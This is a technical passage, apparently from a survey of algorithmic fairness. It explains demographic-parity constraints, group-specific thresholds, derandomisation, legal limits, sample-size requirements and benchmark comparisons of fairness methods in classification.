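The objection that a mixture requires keeping several models is the easiest to answer, since two are enough. In defence of using chance, Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta point out that people often consider a lottery fair, whatever the outcome, if they trust the mechanism. That defence suits allocating scarce places among equally qualified applicants better than it suits a loan decision based on predicted repayment.

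Another reply is that a fixed cut-off also treats similar people differently, since a tiny difference in score can decide whether someone is accepted. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) smooths this jump by randomising the cut-off. In one experiment, its measure of unequal treatment between similar people fell from 3.16 to 0.56, but the F1 score, a measure of predictive performance, also fell, from 0.68 to 0.59. The gap between groups rose from 0.44 to 0.48, so the smoothing did not produce demographic parity by itself. This reply also doesn't cover every mixture, because choosing randomly between two classifiers may still give similar people very different chances of acceptance.

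### Making the decisions deterministic

The simplest conversion accepts everyone whose acceptance probability is above 1/2. Of the eight applicants, it accepts the three whose probability is 2/3, which changes RD from 0 to −0.25. It works well only when most probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

Hashing preserves the acceptance rates better. A hash function turns a person's features into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but is always the same for the same features. The classifier accepts the person if their acceptance probability is at least this number. If the three applicants in B have different features, about two of them will be accepted on average. If their features are identical, all three get the same decision. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta prove that no deterministic method can avoid this problem when one combination of features is common and its acceptance probability is far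 from both 0 and 1.

They compared the conversions on a task that required similar true-positive rates across groups at several cut-offs. On the law-school training data, a cut-off of 1/2 changed the fairness measure by 0.12, while hashing changed it by 0.01. On COMPAS, both changed it by 0.01. They also proposed dividing similar people into bins whose sizes match the mixture's probabilities and assigning one classifier to each bin. Binning preserved the rates about as well as hashing and needs fewer bins, so similar people share a classifier more often.

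Hashing can treat similar people differently, because a trivial change in someone's features produces a new number. In *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) construct cases where everyone's acceptance probability is close to 1/2. After hashing, any two people receive different decisions about half the time, however similar they are. Using one random cut-off for everyone avoids this but makes the acceptance rates less reliable. For the eight applicants, it is equivalent to drawing one rule for the whole group. As a compromise, Wu, Chen and Liu propose a hash function that tends to give similar people the same number, which requires an agreed measure of similarity.

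Two results from 2026 confirm that common feature combinations are the main obstacle. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) proves that the conversion adds error of order at most √p_max, where p_max is the probability of the most common combination. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* handles common combinations separately when one decision is clearly better for them, and needs no further training runs. Both results concern prediction error, so a developer who uses these conversions still has to measure RD afterwards.

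On real data, replacing a randomised classifier with a deterministic one can make little difference to accuracy and bias. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) compared randomised and deterministic versions of its own methods on four datasets. For the method that enforces fairness during training, accuracy on Adult was 82.8% with the randomised classifier and 82.7% with the deterministic one, and bias was 0.004 to 0.005 for both. On another dataset, ENEM, bias rose from 0.019 with the randomised classifier to 0.029 with the deterministic one.

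Randomisation matters most when there are few combinations of features. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) gives an example in which everyone in A has the same features and B is split equally between two combinations. A deterministic rule can accept only all or none of A, so it achieves parity only by accepting everyone or no one, and either choice misclassifies half the population. Accepting a random half of A and the better-qualified half of B also achieves parity, and lowers the error rate to 3/8.

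## Can the risk difference be corrected by moving thresholds after training?

A bank can change a finished model's risk difference without retraining by giving each group its own cut-off, a common form of post-processing. If the model's probabilities are accurate, two well-chosen cut-offs give the most accurate classifier possible under a limit on the risk difference, and the bank can find them by searching over a single number.

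### The most accurate rule has two thresholds

Let η be the probability that a person has a positive label, given their features and group. (Zhang and colleagues' formula for RD⁺ used the same letter for group A's share.) Accepting the person is a mistake with probability 1 − η, and rejecting them is a mistake with probability η. Without a fairness limit, the most accurate rule therefore accepts everyone whose η is above 1/2.

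Now add a price λ for each unit of risk difference, as in the reductions method. Accepting a member of A costs an extra λ/p_A, and accepting a member of B saves λ/p_B, where p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of the population. Acceptance is the cheaper decision when

η > 1/2 + λ/(2p_A) for a member of A,

η > 1/2 − λ/(2p_B) for a member of B.

The two-threshold rule minimises error + λ · RD, because for each person it makes the decision that adds less to this sum. Suppose that at some positive λ the rule's risk difference is exactly the limit, τ. No other classifier has a lower sum, so none with a risk difference of τ or less can have a lower error than the two-threshold rule.

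Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derived this form for approximate parity; earlier results had covered only exact parity. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, also proved that separate thresholds for each group are optimal under a limit on the difference or ratio of acceptance rates. *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021) derives the same shift when there are two labels.

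Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and η is spread evenly between 0.2 and 1 in A and between 0 and 0.8 in B.

| Limit on RD | λ | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Acceptance rate of A | Acceptance rate of B | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 28.75% |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 29.55% |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 30.00% |

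Lowering RD from 0.25 to 0.05 adds 0.8 percentage points of error, and removing the last 0.05 adds another 0.45. Error rises faster as RD falls because the first decisions to change are those for people with η close to 1/2, where the model's predictions were least certain. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) proves that the lowest achievable error is always a convex function of the limit on RD.

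When the groups differ in size, the smaller group's threshold moves further, because changing one decision in that group changes its acceptance rate more. If group B makes up a fifth of the population, its threshold moves four times as far as A's.

### A search over one number

Zeng and colleagues show that raising λ never increases the rule's RD, and that moving λ away from 0 never reduces its error. The developer therefore wants the λ closest to 0 that meets the limit. If the unconstrained rule already meets it, λ stays at 0. If A's acceptance rate is too high, the developer repeatedly halves a range of λ values to find where RD crosses τ. SearchFair uses the same kind of search, but here each step only requires recounting the decisions, not training a new classifier. The size of λ never needs to exceed the smaller group's share, because at that size one of the thresholds has reached 0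 or 1. Halving a range from 0 to 0.5 fifteen times determines λ to within about 0.00002.

The paper contains two errors that would affect an implementation. One corollary omits the 2 from the denominator of the shift for demographic parity, which would move each threshold twice as far as necessary. The pseudocode for the search also keeps the wrong half of the range.

The flat stretches and jumps that stop gradient descent from working do not affect the threshold search, which only requires counting decisions. The method is also consistent with the hardness results for linear rules. Those results concern the best rule in a restricted family, while the two-threshold rule is the best of all rules but depends on η, which can itself be hard to learn. If a linear model misses important patterns, moving its thresholds may not produce the best fair linear rule.

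With more than two groups, each group has its own threshold shift. For exact parity, the shifts, each multiplied by its group's size, add up to zero, so the search covers one fewer shift than there are groups.

A developer can also correct the scores and keep a single cut-off. Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen (2023) show in *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures* that the most accurate rule with exact parity accepts the same top share of each group. A person's corrected score is the average of η at their rank in each group, weighted by group size. In the example above, someone who ranks above 75% of A has an η of 0.8, and someone at that rank in B has 0.6, so both get a corrected score of 0.7. Accepting everyone with a corrected score of at least 1/2 is the most accurate rule with an RD of 0. The corrected scores have the same distribution in both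 groups, so RD is also 0 at every other cut-off.

### Why ties need a random draw

In the example with eight applicants, several people share a score. Suppose the scores are log-odds, so that the sigmoid turns them into probabilities. The three applicants in A with a score of 1 have an η of 0.73, and the three in B with a score of −1 have an η of 0.27. With groups of equal size, the thresholds are 1/2 + λ and 1/2 − λ.

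| λ | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | RD |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 0 to just below 0.231 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.5 |
| just above 0.231 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | −1 |

The decisions for six people change at the same λ, so RD jumps from 0.5 to −1. Choosing the two thresholds independently doesn't help. With a threshold for each group, the employer can accept none, three or four people in A, and none, one or four in B, so the acceptance rates match only if the employer accepts everyone or no one.

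At λ = 0.231, accepting any of the six is exactly as good as rejecting them, so the employer can choose any acceptance probabilities for them that satisfy the limit. The employer could accept all three in A and each of the three in B with probability 2/3, like the mixture of b = 0 and b = 2. Probabilities of 2/3 in A and 1/3 in B would also work, and give both groups an expected rate of 1/2. Either way, the expected error rises from 21% to 33%. With the first option, the employer can instead draw exactly two of the three names in B, which makes the RD 0 every time and not only on average.

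*Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022), an earlier version of Zeng and colleagues' work, already allowed randomised decisions, but only for people exactly at a threshold. A mixture of two classifiers can randomise the decision for everyone on whom they disagree. The simpler theorems avoid ties by assuming that η has a smooth distribution, so that almost nobody is exactly at a threshold. That assumption fails for a small decision tree, which gives everyone at the same leaf the same probability.

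### What happens if the probabilities are wrong?

A developer can keep RD within the limit on a sample even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, because RD depends only on the decisions. Errors in the probabilities affect the accuracy of the decisions instead. Suppose the model in the uniform example overstates η by 0.1 for everyone in B. Searching for exact parity then gives λ = 0.05 and accepts 56% of each group instead of 50%. The overall error is 30.3%, compared with 30.0% at the correct thresholds.

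The loss is small because the model still ranks people correctly within each group. Moving thresholds cannot correct a poor ranking. Before moving them, a developer should therefore check, for each group, how well the model ranks people and whether its probabilities match the observed frequencies.

To apply the two-threshold rule, a bank must also know each applicant's group when it makes the decision. The bank may not have that information, or the law may forbid its use.

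### The best rule that cannot see the group

A group-blind rule can only use what the features reveal about group membership. Let η(x) now be the probability of a positive label given the features alone, and let g(x) be group A's share among people with features x. Accepting such a person changes RD in proportion to g(x) − p_A, so the best rule accepts when

η(x) > 1/2 + λ · (g(x) − p_A) / (2 · p_A · p_B).

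The threshold is higher for people whose features are more common in A and lower for people whose features are more common in B. With equal groups and λ = 0.2, the threshold varies as follows.

| Share of A among people with the same features | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.34 |

If the features determine the group, g(x) is always 0 or 1, and the formula gives the same two thresholds as before. On Adult, the other features identify a person's sex almost perfectly in the sample, so removing the sex column may make little difference to how well the best fair rule can perform.

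To apply the formula, Menon and Williamson train one model to predict the label and another to predict the group, for example by logistic regression, and combine their outputs. Both training problems are convex, and changing λ requires no retraining. On German credit data, with groups defined by age, this method was generally competitive with Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint and made fewer errors at strict fairness levels. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends person-specific thresholds to several sensitive attributes at once.

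### Losing a place to someone ranked lower in the same group

Suppose two women, both in group B, apply for a job under the thresholds in the table. One has an η of 0.60 but features that are 90% typical of men, so her threshold is 0.66 and the rule rejects her. The other has an η of 0.40 but features that are 10% typical of men, so her threshold is 0.34 and the rule accepts her. Without the fairness limit, the rule would have accepted the first woman and rejected the second.

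Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove that such reversals are usually unavoidable under the best group-blind rule with exact parity. ("Unawareness" is their term for a rule that cannot see the group.) They assume two groups, a smoothness condition that excludes ties, and features that never reveal anyone's group with certainty. One of three things must then be true:

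- The fair rule accepts everyone the unconstrained rule accepted.
- The fair rule accepts no one the unconstrained rule rejected.
- With positive probability, two members of the same group swap places: the unconstrained rule accepted the first and rejected the second, and the fair rule does the opposite.

So reversals occur whenever the correction both adds and removes acceptances. This follows from the formula because, when A is the favoured group, the correction rejects people with features typical of A and accepts people with features typical of B, and each group contains people of both kinds.

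The result for numerical scores is stronger because it covers every fair score with finite variance, not just the most accurate one. If the best unconstrained score violates demographic parity, any group-blind score that satisfies parity must reorder some people within at least one group. Group-aware rules can avoid this, because a single threshold within each group never reverses anyone's order.

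Lipton and colleagues had already produced such reversals in experiments. In their simulated hiring data, past decisions depended only on work experience, and women had less experience and longer hair than men on average. Zafar and colleagues' method brought the hiring rates of men and women close together by rewarding long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted some long-haired men who had too little experience to be hired otherwise.

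They then used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost the same admission rates, so they created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted gender only slightly better than chance. In the test half of the data, the same method newly rejected 43 students, including 5 women, the group it was supposed to help. It raised the ratio of women's to men's admission rates from 71.4% to at most 77.6%. Separate thresholds for men and women raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to nearly 100% with a drop in accuracy of less than one percentage point.

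### The same thresholds through training data or training weights

Zeng and colleagues also use the two-threshold rule to derive methods that act before or during training. Let t be the threshold the rule gives a group. The in-processing method trains a classifier with a loss of t for wrongly accepting a member of that group and 1 − t for wrongly rejecting one. Accepting then has the lower expected loss exactly when η is above t. In the uniform example with τ = 0.05, the loss for a wrong acceptance is 0.58 in A and 0.42 in B, and the loss for a wrong rejection is 0.42 in A and 0.58 in B.

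The pre-processing method achieves the same effect by resampling. Within each group, it multiplies the number of negative cases by t and the number of positive cases by 1 − t, up to a common factor. An ordinary classifier trained on the new data, with access to group membership, then uses a threshold of 1/2, which corresponds to a threshold of t in the original population. Making the labels independent of the group would not guarantee parity, because the features can still differ between groups.

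For members of A, doubling these costs gives 1 + λ/p_A and 1 − λ/p_A, which are the weights in Bendekgey and Sudderth's log-sigmoid difference. This may explain why that surrogate performed so well without a guarantee. If no weight is negative, a sufficiently flexible model that minimises the weighted log loss over the whole population makes the same decisions as the best fair rule. If group membership is not an input to the model, the same weights lead to the group-blind rule.

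However, every new λ changes the weights or the data, so the model needs more training. Zeng and colleagues limit the extra training by adjusting λ 15 times during a single run. They tested all three methods with small neural networks on 50 random splits of each dataset. The groups were men and women in Adult, and white and non-white people in COMPAS and the law-school data. The table gives average risk differences.

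| Dataset | τ | Resampling | Weighted training | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.04 | 0.038 | 0.036 | 0.040 |
| Adult | 0.08 | 0.075 | 0.079 | 0.082 |
| COMPAS | 0.06 | 0.056 | 0.087 | 0.062 |
| COMPAS | 0.12 | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Law school | 0.032 | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.032 |

Most of the average risk differences were close to the chosen limit, τ, and moving the thresholds came closest overall. An average near τ still means many individual runs exceeded it. On COMPAS with τ = 0.06, the risk difference under the thresholds method had a standard deviation of 0.034 across runs. On simulated data, where Zeng and colleagues could calculate the best possible accuracy (72.7%), all three methods reached 72.2% at exact parity.

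### Is it fair to use different thresholds?

If the threshold is 0.58 for group A and 0.42 for group B, an applicant with an η of 0.5 gets the job only if they belong to B. Critics object that group membership alone then decides between two people with the same η. A group-blind rule always treats two people with identical features the same.

Lipton and colleagues reply that group-blind correction also relies on group membership, but infers it from other features. This gives developers a reason to add features such as hair length, which predict group membership but not job performance. Separate thresholds are at least as accurate for the same acceptance rates, and they preserve the ranking of people within each group. When A is the favoured group, B's threshold falls, so nobody in B loses a place. People outside the development team can also debate two thresholds more easily than a limit on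 a covariance. Separate thresholds also leave the model's probabilities unchanged, whereas a constraint during training changes them in ways that are hard to interpret.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds an argument about the incentives that a group-blind correction creates in computer science admissions. The correction favours applicants in fields that more women have chosen in the past, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants in male-dominated fields such as machine learning. A woman who wants to enter machine learning is then worse off, and the correction may reinforce the division it was meant to reduce.

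These arguments count against blindness, but they don't show that a lower threshold for B is justified. Lipton and colleagues accept that a lower threshold may itself be discrimination in some settings. Whether it is justified depends largely on whether the labels are right. In the earlier example, managers recorded 10 of the 50 good workers in B as failures. If they made these mistakes at random, the recorded η in B is 0.8 times the true one, so a threshold of 0.40 accepts exactly those whose true probability of doing the job well is above 0.5. If the records had been accurate, the same threshold would accept some people who are more likely to fail than to succeed.

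### The legal position in the United States and the EU

Using a separate threshold for each group may be illegal in American hiring. Since 1991, Title VII has made it unlawful to "use different cutoff scores" for employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The statute does not define such tests, so an employer could argue that a model that scores CVs is not one, but the wording closely describes group thresholds. In 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

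Group-blind correction may not be legally safe either. Lipton and colleagues argue that a rule that reconstructs the group from other features should be as legally suspect as one that uses the group openly. The Office of Legal Counsel objects to race-neutral measures that aim to change the racial balance, and this objection would also apply to group-blind limits on RD between racial groups.

EU law also starts from equal treatment but leaves more room for positive action. The EU treaties let member states give the under-represented sex specific advantages in working life, within limits set by the Court of Justice. In *Marschall* (1997), the court accepted a preference for women over equally qualified men, provided that an individual man's circumstances could still change the decision in his favour. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that gave posts to less qualified candidates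 of the under-represented sex. By analogy, favouring one sex only among tied candidates is easier to defend than lowering the threshold for that sex, which accepts people with a lower η.

EU data protection law is a separate obstacle because it restricts the processing of sensitive data such as ethnic origin. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. That permission does not by itself make it lawful to apply different thresholds to different ethnic groups.

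## Do the methods hold up on new data, and which works best?

A developer who has limited the risk difference (RD) on the training data still needs to know whether the limit holds for future applicants. They can test this directly by measuring RD on people the model has not seen, but a few hundred people per group are often too few to tell whether a classifier meets the limit.

### How many people does a test need?

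The confidence interval in the first section rests on the variance of the sample risk difference. If the developer chose the classifier without using the test set, this variance is at most

¼ · (1/n_A + 1/n_B),

because a(1 − a) is never above 1/4 for any acceptance rate a. With 500 people per group and acceptance rates near 0.25, the 95% margin of error is about 0.05, as large as a common tolerance. A classifier whose true gap is exactly 0.05 would then pass a test of |RD| ≤ 0.05 about half the time.

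A developer who wants stronger evidence can set a stricter limit on the sample gap. The last column of the table gives the limit that a classifier with a true gap of 0.05 would meet only 5% of the time.

| People per group | 95% margin | Largest sample gap that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.170 | none |
| 500 | 0.054 | 0.005 |
| 2,000 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.040 |

With 500 people per group, this test is so strict that even a perfectly fair classifier passes only about one time in seven.

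The margin depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. If only 50 of 1,000 people are from B, the margin at the same acceptance rates is 0.12, and adding 10,000 people from A barely changes it.

Sampling error also affects the averages in published tables. Most papers average |RD| over several runs, so positive and negative differences don't cancel out. A classifier with a true RD of 0 would average an |RD| of 0.022 on test sets with 500 people per group. An average of 0.02 on a test of that size is therefore consistent with exact parity.

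Choosing among many models causes the opposite error. Suppose a developer has 20 classifiers, each with a true gap of 0.05, and tests each on a separate sample with 500 people per group. The chance that at least one shows a gap of 0.01 or less is about 70%. If the developer tests them all on the same people, the errors in the measured gaps are correlated, so the effect is smaller. It is safest to choose a model on one dataset and measure its gap on another.

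### Small batches distort the penalty

Neural networks usually train on small random batches, because computing the gradient on the whole dataset at every step would take too long. A small batch gives a very noisy estimate of RD. If a classifier accepts half of each group, its true RD is 0, but batches with 32 people from each group have an average |RD| of about 0.10.

For a penalty on the square of RD, the average over batches is

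RD² + a(1 − a)/n_A + b(1 − b)/n_B,

where a and b are the population acceptance rates and n_A and n_B are the numbers in the batch. The extra terms favour classifiers that accept almost no one or almost everyone. With 32 people per group, the fair classifier in the example has an average penalty of 0.0156. A classifier that accepts 15% of A and 5% of B has an average penalty of 0.0155, although its RD is 0.10. With 320 people per group, the penalties are 0.0016 and 0.0105, so the fair classifier is clearly better.

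Gradient training replaces the decisions with a surrogate φ, so the extra terms become the variance of φ within each group, divided by the number of that group's members in the batch. The penalty therefore pushes φ towards the same value for everyone in a group, which makes the classifier less informative. Yao and colleagues point out that the variance of the surrogate risk difference is bounded if φ stays between 0 and 1, but not if φ is linear. With a linear φ, one extreme score in a batch can dominate the update.

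A different problem with a penalty on |RD| is that the direction of its gradient depends on which group appears to have the higher acceptance rate in the batch. If the true rates are 52.5% in A and 47.5% in B, about 30% of batches with 32 people per group show a higher rate in B, and on those batches the penalty pushes the model in the wrong direction.

### Balanced batches and other remedies

If B makes up 5% of the data, an ordinary batch of 64 people contains about three members of B, and roughly one batch in 27 contains none. Balanced batches solve this by drawing a fixed number of people at random from each group, such as 32. The average of φ over each group's sample is an unbiased estimate of that group's average, so the batch gradient of the signed surrogate risk difference, RD_φ, is also unbiased. If the groups differ in size in the full dataset, the developer must also weight each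 group's prediction loss by its true share of the data, or the smaller group's errors will count too much in training.

Methods that hold the multiplier λ fixed during each update penalise λ · RD_φ, so an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the signed RD_φ is enough for them. It is not enough for a squared penalty, whose gradient is 2 · RD_φ times the gradient of RD_φ. Estimating both factors from the same batch makes their errors correlated, which biases the product. A developer can avoid this bias by estimating each factor from a separate, independent batch.

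Another remedy is to subtract the estimated bias:

(batch RD_φ)² − s_A²/n_A − s_B²/n_B,

where s_A² and s_B² are the sample variances of φ in the two groups. This requires at least two people from each group. *Metrizing Fairness* (2022) uses the same kind of correction for a penalty on the distance between the groups' whole score distributions. It also proves that, without a correction, a large class of such penalties is too high on average in any finite sample.

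The researchers tested the correction on a dataset about drug use, with 1,413 people for training and 472 for testing. They measured unfairness by the largest |RD| at any cut-off. Without a penalty, the largest |RD| was about 0.20 and accuracy was at least 80%. The uncorrected penalty reduced unfairness, but the results depended heavily on the batch size. With the correction, unfairness stayed low and accuracy stayed high whatever the batch size.

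A developer can also rewrite the squared penalty as

RD_φ² = maximum over v of (2v · RD_φ − v²).

For a fixed v, this is linear in RD_φ, so each person contributes a separate term and even a batch of one person gives an unbiased gradient. Training then alternates between updating the model and updating v, much as methods with Lagrange multipliers do. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021) uses a different penalty that also has unbiased gradients, and proves that its algorithm converges to an approximate solution at any batch size.

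### Does fairness in training carry over?

Correct gradients help a model keep the risk difference within the limit on its training data, but the model may still overfit those data. For example, Khatti and colleagues bound the risk difference only on the training sample, so their theorem does not cover new applicants.

Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained neural networks on COMPAS with and without fairness penalties, using gender as the sensitive attribute. The gap was larger on test data than on training data for ordinary training and for all three fairness methods, especially with few training cases. Some fairness methods slightly reduced this increase, while others made it larger, in some cases doubling it.

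Laakom and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the gap increases, on average, from training data to new data. The bound depends on how much information the trained model contains about the features and group memberships of its training cases, but not their labels, because RD does not use labels. For two groups of equal size, it is roughly √(8I/n), where n is the number of training cases and I is the information in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). For large networks, I can be so high that the bound is useless, so they also develop versions that are easier to compute.

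They compare against the average gap on new samples of the same size, not the population risk difference. That average is above 0 even for a perfectly fair classifier, as the example with batches shows.

Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, bound the distance from the population figure itself. If the model contains at most κ nats of information about the training features and groups, the average difference between the sample and population values of |RD| is at most

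(1/p_A + 1/p_B) · √((κ + ln 2)/(2n)),

where p_A and p_B are the groups' population shares, which the theorem takes as known. Choosing one classifier from a fixed list of N candidates reveals at most ln N nats. The table shows how many people are enough to keep the bound at 0.05.

| Choice of classifier | κ | Equal groups | B is 5% of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 0 | 2,200 | 61,000 |
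| Best of 20 | 3 | 11,800 | 327,000 |
| Best of 22,000 | 10 | 34,200 | 948,000 |

These figures are sufficient but may be more than a developer needs. They also apply to the average over training runs, so a particular model can do worse.

Each further use of the data adds to κ, so if a developer trains a model, checks the gap by group, adjusts λ and trains again, the information from every round counts. Zamani and colleagues also warn against trusting the training gap just because a model reveals almost nothing about who belongs to which group. The model may still have memorised the other features, which would make its training gap an unreliable guide to the gap in the population.

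### Guarantees for a single classifier

Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, offer a guarantee closer to what an employer needs. A developer chooses a limit α and a failure probability δ, and the procedure returns a classifier whose population unfairness is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds for a finite sample, without assumptions about the shape of the distribution. The closely related methods they review meet the limit only approximately, with an error that vanishes as the sample grows, or depend on how accurate the original model is.

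The procedure corrects the output of any kind of existing model. It works whether or not group membership is available at decision time, and it may randomise some decisions.

A simpler version for group thresholds shows how such a guarantee is possible. The developer trains a model on one dataset and then chooses thresholds on a second dataset with n people per group. By a classical result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, there is at least a 95% chance that the sample acceptance rates in both groups are within

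ε = √(ln 80 / (2n))

of the population rates at every threshold simultaneously. The population risk difference is then within 2ε of the sample one, whichever thresholds the developer picks. To guarantee |RD| ≤ τ, the developer looks for thresholds with a sample gap of at most τ − 2ε.

With 10,000 people per group, 2ε is 0.03, so a tolerance of 0.05 requires a sample gap of at most 0.02. This limit is stricter than the 0.04 in the earlier table because it accounts for a search through every pair of thresholds, whereas the table concerned a single classifier fixed in advance. With fewer than about 3,500 people per group, 2ε is above 0.05 and this simple method cannot guarantee the tolerance.

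Rejecting everyone guarantees fairness, so accuracy matters too. For equality of opportunity, Hou and Zhang prove that their method's loss of accuracy is within logarithmic factors of the smallest possible for a method with such a guarantee. Without access to group membership, the loss also depends on how well the features predict the group, and under a very strict limit on unfairness the classifier may be of little use.

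All these results require new applicants to come from the same population as the data. If an employer advertises in different places and attracts different people, the guarantee no longer applies. The employer can still measure RD on the new applicants without waiting for labels.

### Comparing methods by the scores behind them

The largest test to date suggests that correcting a classifier's decisions after training balances accuracy and fairness better than building fairness into training. This contradicts a common view, repeated in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), that methods that act during training typically achieve the best balance.

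Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained and evaluated 11,000 models on six datasets. Five came from the American Community Survey (ACS), a large US census survey, and covered tasks such as predicting income, employment and health insurance. The sixth was a survey of medical spending. For the main experiments, they combined four ordinary types of model with five fairness methods, including the reductions method, to get 20 algorithms. They trained each 50 times with different settings, which gave 1,000 models per dataset.

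Two models are hard to compare if one is more accurate and the other is fairer. Suppose model 1 has an accuracy of 80% and a gap of 0.20, while model 2 has an accuracy of 77% and a gap of 0.05. Model 2 may be less accurate because of its fairness limit or because its scores are worse. To separate these two causes, Cruz and Hardt "unprocessed" every model by choosing the group thresholds that make it most accurate, regardless of fairness. If model 2 then reaches only 79%, model 1 has the better scores for accurate classification, and it should still be more accurate than model 2 when its thresholds are adjusted to a gap of 0.05.

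On each dataset, adjusting the group thresholds of the single model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing produced classifiers that matched or beat all the other models across the range of fairness limits, within 95% confidence intervals. The reductions method was among the best of the training methods, but it took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model it was based on.

Despite this result, fairness methods may still be useful during training. On three of the five ACS datasets, a fairness method produced the model with the best scores, though Cruz and Hardt suggest that some of these methods may have benefited from using more computing power. The result also covers only tabular data, where standard methods probably come close to the best possible scores, and not images or text.

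Most importantly for RD, the comparison constrained equalised odds rather than demographic parity. There is good reason to expect a similar result for demographic parity, because using a separate threshold for each of the two groups is optimal when the predicted probabilities are accurate. Zeng and colleagues' smaller experiments, where adjusting thresholds came closest to the chosen RD, also support this. But neither the theory nor these experiments show that thresholds would perform best in an equally large comparison on demographic parity. A bank also cannot apply group thresholds if it cannot use group membership when it makes decisions.

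### Neural networks trained with constraints

In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) tested constrained training with small batches. They trained a small network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, using 17,917 Oklahoma records from the ACS income data. The groups were white and non-white people, and race was removed from the features.

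The researchers compared four ways of enforcing a hard constraint against both ordinary training and training with a penalty from the FAIRRET library. The augmented Lagrangian and its smoothed version combine multipliers with a squared penalty. The switching method reduces the prediction loss when the constraint holds and reduces the constraint violation when it does not. The stochastic ghost method solves a simplified version of the constrained problem at every step. The table shows averages over ten runs on test data. For two groups, the published fairness measure is half of |RD|, so the values in the table are twice the published ones.

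| Training | RD | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 0.20 | 20.9% |
| Penalty | 0.18 | 21.1% |
| Switching | 0.21 | 21.2% |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 0.17 | 22.3% |
| Stochastic ghost | 0.17 | 23.9% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.12 | 24.4% |

None of the methods came near a risk difference of 0.05. The lowest value may be partly luck, since the same models had an average risk difference of 0.17 on the training data.

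The main reason is that the constraint limited the difference between the groups' average losses to 0.005, rather than limiting the difference between their acceptance rates. It used the loss because the loss is continuous. A perfect classifier has no loss in either group, but its risk difference (RD) on these data would be 0.10, since 30.8% of white people and 20.7% of non-white people have positive labels. The penalty also didn't target RD, but the gap in accuracy. The experiment therefore compares methods of optimisation, and provides little evidence of how well they would enforce a limit on RD.

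A penalty can be very sensitive to its weight. On validation data, raising the weight from 2 to 3 increased the average loss from 0.42 to 0.54, and a weight of 4 raised it to 0.68, about the same as before training. In a second experiment, with five groups defined by marital status, a well-tuned penalty performed about as well as the constrained methods, but one group exceeded its limit on the test data. Kliachkin and colleagues note that no existing algorithm has a convergence guarantee for problems as general as theirs.

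### Other comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work builds fairness into a model before it is applied to the developer's data. A tabular foundation model is a network trained in advance on many tables, which can then make predictions for a new one. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* trains such models entirely on artificial data and evaluates them on 120 tasks from the ACS, as well as on Adult, COMPAS, German credit and a diabetes dataset. On the datasets from outside the ACS, a moderate version reduced the gaps in demographic parity and two other measures by 39% to 50%, and accuracy by 5.2%, compared with a similar model without the fairness training. The fairest version reduced the gaps by 82% to 89%. The reductions in the gaps are relative, so they do not show whether a model meets a given tolerance. For example, halving a risk difference of 0.20 still leaves 0.10.

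Methods can give much less consistent results on a real task than on data designed to suit them. *FairSelect* (2026) found that individual methods reduced bias as expected in datasets with artificially added bias. On a real clinical task, only a minority of runs with a single method improved the fairness measures, and many had no benefit or widened the gaps between subgroups. Combinations of methods were more likely to improve both demographic parity and equalised odds. But trying more combinations makes it more likely that one will look good by chance, so the best-performing combination needs to be tested on new data.

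A lower RD can also come with larger gaps on other measures. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) tested existing fairness methods on the COMPAS, Adult, German credit and bank marketing datasets. The methods shifted unfairness from some measures to others without improving all of them. More accurate predictions reduced the total unfairness across the measures.

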